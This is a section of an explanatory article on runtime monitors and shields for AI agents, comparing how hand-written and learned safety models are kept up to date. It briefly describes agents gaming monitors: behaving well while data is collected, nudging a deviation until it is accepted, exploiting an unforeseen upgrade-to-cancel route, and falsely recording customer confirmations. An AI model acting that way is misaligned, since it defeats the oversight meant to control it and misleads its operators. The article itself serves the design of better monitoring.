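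Because the rules are Lean programs, Lean can also search for a permissible version of a blocked call and prove that the rules allow it. If a customer has received $450 and the agent proposes $100, the search could suggest $50. Sankar and colleagues tried this on recorded τ²-bench runs. The search found a permissible version for 88 of the 252 calls that LeanGuard had blocked because of their arguments, in a median of 2 milliseconds. For 64 of the 88, the repair changed the refund destination to the original payment method. The agents never received the suggestions, so the test doesn't show whether the suggestions would help.

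To look for violations that the formal rules missed, Sankar and colleagues had a language-model judge compare the τ²-bench runs with the original written policies. It flagged 9.7% of runs without a monitor and 6.5% with LeanGuard and explanations. LeanGuard had approved every call that ran in the second group, so a bug in applying the rules could not explain the flags. An audit found that some flags were the judge's mistakes. For example, it flagged 18 activations of phone roaming that were allowed because the customer's line was abroad. Other flags involved requirements that the Lean rules left out, or false records that a customer had confirmed a change.

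## Can the state model be learned, and how is it kept up to date?

A state model that passes every check can become wrong when the shop changes. Suppose the shop starts sending large orders in several parcels and adds the status "partly delivered" to its database. Rule B allows a refund only if the status is "delivered", so the monitor blocks a refund for a shirt from the first parcel while the second is on its way. If the programmer had written "block refunds on orders that are processed or in transit", the monitor would allow refunds on the whole order, including items still in the warehouse. Both versions were correct when the database had only three statuses.

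### How a hand-written model ages

The state model can become outdated when tools or rules change, as well as when the database does. If the refund tool gains an optional currency parameter, a counter that ignores it will add €100 and $100 and get 200. The rules change if the manager lowers the $500 limit. Agents also find sequences of actions that nobody foresaw, like the airline agent that upgraded a ticket to make it cancellable.

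*REGAL* (2026), a design for agents that query company data, uses the term "tool drift" for a related problem, in which a tool's description and its program change separately until they no longer match. It prevents this by generating both from a single registry. The shop could similarly generate the monitor's list of statuses from the database definition and refuse to release a new version while any status has no rule. This would catch "partly delivered" on the day somebody added it, although a person would still have to decide how rule B should apply to it.

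Without such a check, drift is hard to find by reading. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) is a case study of the rules that guide coding agents in a software repository. Drift between the written guidance and the changing files was the largest class of problem it recorded, at 40.7%, and a single audit by a language model missed half of it. These figures come from one case, but they suggest that occasional review is not enough. A monitor that learned from the agent's runs might need less review.

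### Learning a shield while the agent runs

A shield needs a policy and an abstraction of the environment. Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, kept the hand-written policy but had a program infer the abstraction while the agent was learning its task. The program repeats three steps:

1. Store the recorded runs as a tree, with a separate state for every sequence of events so far.
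2. Merge two states if no recorded continuation had different results after them.
3. Compute a shield from the merged automaton.

The second step approximates the Myhill–Nerode criterion, using only the recorded continuations instead of every possible one. Merging lets the shield generalize. Suppose a robot hit a wall when it turned left after one route, and a second route has so far produced the same results as the first. If the program merges the two, the shield blocks the left turn after the second route too, even though the robot has never turned left there.

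Early in training, there is little evidence that any two states differ, so the standard algorithm would merge too many of them. One crash could then make the shield block harmless actions elsewhere. Waga and colleagues therefore merge two states only if they share a long enough continuation in the recordings.

They also treat actions that the agent has never tried as safe, because blocking them would keep the agent from exploring. The shield therefore offers no protection at the start, and the agent has to cause some violations before the shield can prevent similar ones. The proof of safety applies only once the learned automaton allows for everything the real system can do.

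In seven simulated tasks, agents with this shield had fewer training episodes with undesired behaviour than unshielded agents. The reduction was about 77% in a car-racing game but only 20% in a grid shared by two robots, where the average fell from 6,996 episodes to 5,623. In the grid, controllers trained with the shield avoided violations in 73% of test episodes, compared with 80% for those trained without it, probably because the merging had also blocked useful exploration. With the shield, training a simulated self-driving car took 168 minutes instead of 14.

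These tasks suited the method because Waga and colleagues had removed all the randomness that the shield couldn't observe. Thousands of failures are also acceptable in a simulation, but not in a shop that pays real refunds. The shop could train the shield in simulation, but somebody would have to write the simulation and update it whenever the real shop changed.

### Predicting danger from recorded runs

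*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) learns from recordings made before the monitor is used. In one example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. A designer chooses yes-or-no questions relevant to this rule: whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. Each possible combination of answers is a state.

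A program then counts how often each state followed each other state. In the example, the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off at 184 recorded steps. The stove was on at the next step in 31 of those cases, so the estimated probability of that transition is 31/184, or about 17%. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one.

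While the agent runs, ProbGuard uses the chain to estimate the probability that the run will stay safe. If this is below a threshold θ, ProbGuard can stop the agent or add a warning to its prompt. The table shows the results for household tasks, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent and each chain built from 30 recorded runs per task.

| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
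| Stop at θ = 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop at θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop at θ = 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop at θ = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn at θ = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping at θ = 0.9 prevented nearly all unsafe runs but also most of the useful work. The warning was a better compromise, although one run in seven was still unsafe.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether ProbGuard could predict traffic violations in seven simulated driving scenarios. The driving software, Apollo, doesn't use a language model. The longest warning came 38.66 seconds before the violation, at a threshold of θ = 0.7. But at that threshold ProbGuard also raised an alarm in every safe scenario, so the early warning is little evidence that it can predict violations. At θ = 0.3 it raised no false alarms, and the average warning time ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds across scenarios. A 0.01-second warning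 is too short to be useful, because a single check takes about 0.1 seconds.

ProbGuard learns only the probabilities. People still define which states are unsafe, choose the questions, and list the transitions that can't happen. This took about 200 lines of Python for the household tasks and 250 for driving. If they leave out a relevant question, more recordings won't help. For the refund agent, if the only question about money were whether the session has refunded more than $250, ProbGuard would predict the same risk for totals of $260 and $490, even though another $100 refund would break rule C only in the second case. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their statistical guarantees don't cover such gaps.

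### Rules from the agent's own failures

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MetaAct*, have a language model propose the rules themselves. One of their benchmarks, ScienceWorld, is a text-based science laboratory. In some tasks, the agent must select the thermometer before the object it is testing, and the wrong order can end the task immediately. MetaAct turns such failures into constraints as follows:

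1. A language model receives recordings of failed and successful runs of the same type of task.
2. It picks a type of rule from a fixed menu and fills in the details, such as which action must come first.
3. Ordinary code turns this into a filter and replays the recordings through it. To pass, the filter must block something in at least 30% of the failed runs, at most 10% of the actions in successful runs, and at most 15% of the actions that had an effect in successful or nearly successful runs.
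4. If the filter fails, the model receives examples of its mistakes and tries again, for up to three rounds in total.

Learning a filter requires successful runs as well as failed ones. In an early experiment on WebShop, a simulated online shop, the model received only failed runs and proposed a filter that would have blocked 61.4% of the successful ones.

Zhao and colleagues compared these filters with the same lessons written into the agent's prompt. On ScienceWorld, 70% of runs broke the rules with no lessons, 70% with written lessons, and none with the filters. On WebShop, the figures were 40%, 39% and 1%. The near-zero rates are unsurprising because they used the same filters to count violations. The task scores, which rose by 10.1 points on ScienceWorld and 8.0 on WebShop, are better evidence.

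The menu has six types of rule:

- one action must come before another,
- the agent may not immediately repeat an action that changed nothing,
- the agent may not repeat an action whose effect has already occurred,
- the agent may not return to a place it has already visited since a certain action,
- a vague reference such as "the substance" means the item implied by the goal, and
- an action may apply only to items named in the goal.

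The first type could require an identity check before a refund, as rule A does. None of the six types can add up refunds or look up an order's status, so MetaAct could not learn rule B or rule C however many failures it recorded.

MetaAct is limited by more than its menu of rule types. It produced accepted rules for only 10 of the 30 ScienceWorld task types, and that number didn't increase when Zhao and colleagues added the fourth type of rule to cover a common failure. In 71% of rejections, the model had described a problem, but its proposed rule didn't match what the agent had done, so it blocked nothing in the failed runs.

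Replay filtered out many bad rules. On new recordings, accepted rules had a harmful blocking rate of 6.5%, compared with 23.1% for rejected rules. On ScienceWorld, agents scored about the same with learned rules as with hand-written ones, but the uncertainty was about 13 points either way, so we can't tell from this test which are better.

### Preparing for rules that change

Sometimes the designers know in advance how the rules may vary. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that discovers obstacles as it moves. Each obstacle adds a rule against entering part of the area around the robot. If this area is divided into 400 squares, there are 2⁴⁰⁰ possible combinations of blocked squares, far too many to prepare a shield for each.

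They instead compute one shield per square in advance. When the robot detects obstacles, the program combines the corresponding shields, first keeping only the actions that all of them permit. This can leave dead ends, because an action that is safe under each rule separately may lead to a state where the rules together permit nothing. The program therefore also removes actions that could lead to a dead end. With the shop's two notification rules, for example, it would remove the option of a refund before a manager has approved the notification.

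Preparing the shields took between 3 and 19 minutes, depending on how finely the program divided the area. Combining them during the run took from a fraction of a second to a few seconds per step, which was up to five times faster than computing a new shield each time.

The new shield may have no safe action for the robot's current position. Corsi and colleagues handle this by having the robot keep using the old shield until a new one covers its position. The old shield can still keep the robot safe within the area it had already observed, because it treats everything beyond the robot's view as an obstacle and the obstacles don't move. However, the robot sometimes got stuck.

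A change to the refund limit is harder to apply during a session. Suppose the manager lowers the limit from $500 to $300 when a session's refunds already total $400. The total can't go down, so a monitor that waited for the session to comply with the new limit before switching would apply the old one until the session ended. The shop has to decide whether the new limit covers open sessions. If it does, the monitor can refuse further refunds in this session.

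Preparation also helps only with changes that somebody anticipated. The shop could make the $500 limit a setting, so the manager can change it without a programmer. But if nobody expected orders to arrive in parts, the prepared rules won't cover the state "partly delivered".

### What past runs can't show

Suppose one session in 10,000 involves a new kind of fraud, and the shop has recordings of 1,000 sessions. The probability that none of them contains the fraud is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. The shop would need to record about 30,000 sessions to have a 95% chance of capturing at least one case.

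A learning program has to assign some probability to events it hasn't recorded. For household tasks, ProbGuard adds one imaginary observation to every transition that the designers consider possible. If a state has three possible successors and 184 recorded steps, an unrecorded transition gets a probability of 1/187, or about 0.5%. This estimate is the same whether the true rate is one in a thousand or one in a million. For driving, ProbGuard uses the plain counts, which give unrecorded transitions a probability of zero.

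Wang and colleagues calculated that estimating the probability of staying safe to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, would take 185 to 1,016 runs for driving and, under a stronger guarantee, 530 to 100,000 for the household tasks. They used 30 runs. Even with enough runs, an estimate with a 10-point margin can't distinguish a 0.1% risk from a 5% risk, so the guarantee provides almost no information about rare disasters.

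MetaAct has a similar limit because it needs failures to learn from. It produced no rules on the household benchmark ALFWorld, where the agent rarely failed. A person, by contrast, can write a rule such as "never delete the customer table" before anyone has deleted it.

Learning from successful runs alone has a different weakness. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) builds compact automata from such examples in milliseconds, based on which events directly follow each other. In the simplest automaton of this kind, the latest event is the whole state. Suppose it learns from two legitimate sessions:

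- verify identity, look up order, refund
- look up order, verify identity, answer question

The automaton learns that a session can start with an order lookup and that a refund can follow a lookup. It therefore accepts "look up order, refund", which breaks rule A, even though neither recorded session broke that rule. *AutoSpec* (2026) refines rules using both safe and unsafe runs. This could correct the mistake, but someone has to label the runs first.

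The agent and its monitor also influence which runs are available to learn from. If a learned monitor wrongly blocks every refund on partly delivered orders, the log will never contain a successful one that could correct the monitor. Waga and colleagues acknowledge that their shield restricts its own training data in this way.

The model can also learn the agent's mistakes. Suppose the shop retrains its monitor each month on recent, unreviewed runs, and the agent gradually stops notifying customers after refunds. The monitor will then treat a missing notification as normal. Kaptein and colleagues warn that checks on single steps may miss such gradual changes, and that detecting them requires a baseline. A fixed set of reviewed runs could serve as the baseline, but it would become outdated when the shop changed its procedures.

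An agent could also do this deliberately, by behaving well while the shop collects data or by repeating a small deviation until the monitor accepts it. Kaptein and colleagues assume that agents don't plan around their monitors, which they consider reasonable for current agents. Zhao and colleagues tested MetaAct with errors in its evidence. When 30% of the labels were wrong, the replay test accepted 41% of proposed rules instead of 64%, and the share of harmful rules among those accepted rose only from 8.9% to 11.6%. An agent that chose which runs to corrupt could do more damage than the errors in this test did.

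### What upkeep costs

The table compares what each approach needs and what would happen when "partly delivered" appears.

| Approach | People supply | Data and computing | After the new status appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written refund model | Rules, relevant facts and updates | Almost none | Somebody edits rule B |
| Dynamic shielding | Rules and the observations to record | Many runs, including violations | Untried actions count as safe |
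| ProbGuard | Unsafe states, questions and impossible transitions | 30 runs per task in the tests | Somebody revises the questions and records new runs |
| MetaAct | The menu and a way to score runs | Failed and successful runs; about 21,000 tokens per ScienceWorld task type | No new rule until enough runs have failed |

For the refund agent, the hand-written model is the easiest to maintain. Editing rule B may take one line, but noticing the new status and deciding what the shop wants is harder. Someone still has to make that decision if the model is learned, because logs can show that customers with partly delivered orders often ask for refunds, but not whether the shop should pay. Learning is more useful where the environment's behaviour is complicated, as in traffic, and a disaster is easy to define.

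Learned rules can also increase the number of tokens an agent uses per run. On ScienceWorld, an agent with MetaAct's rules used 84,700 tokens per run, compared with 43,900 for ReAct, a standard agent without them. A blocked agent has to plan again, and runs that would have ended early continue. Checking a rule uses no tokens.

The tests of dynamic shielding, ProbGuard and MetaAct never changed a tool or a database partway through, so they don't measure how much learning the state model would reduce maintenance. A cautious team could let a program propose changes and have a person approve them, as AWS's Greenlight does. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026), which describes a monitor for outdated agent skills, likewise recommends reviewing suggested repairs before using them.

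Two automatic checks can make the review easier. *VEPA* (2026), a method for revising formal policies after observed failures, checks whether the new rules conflict with each other and whether they reverse previously correct decisions. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) first runs a new policy in "shadow mode", where it evaluates a sample of real traffic without affecting anyone, and compares its decisions with those of the current policy. If the shop tested a new rule B this way, the two policies should disagree mostly about partly delivered orders. Any other disagreements would point to a mistake in the edit.

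Old rules also need to be removed. When Zhao and colleagues combined about 33 learned rules with overlapping scopes, the filter blocked 51% of actions, compared with 35% when each task used only its own rules. MetaAct can retire a rule that performs badly once it has been used four times, but only 2 of its 23 ScienceWorld constraints were used that often, so the feature had no effect on the results. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* suggests a more direct test for rules in an agent's prompt. After each model upgrade, the developer takes the rule out, reruns the task that led to it, and archives the rule if the result doesn't change. This test is less suitable for rule A, which the shop needs even if a new model always verifies customers during the rerun.
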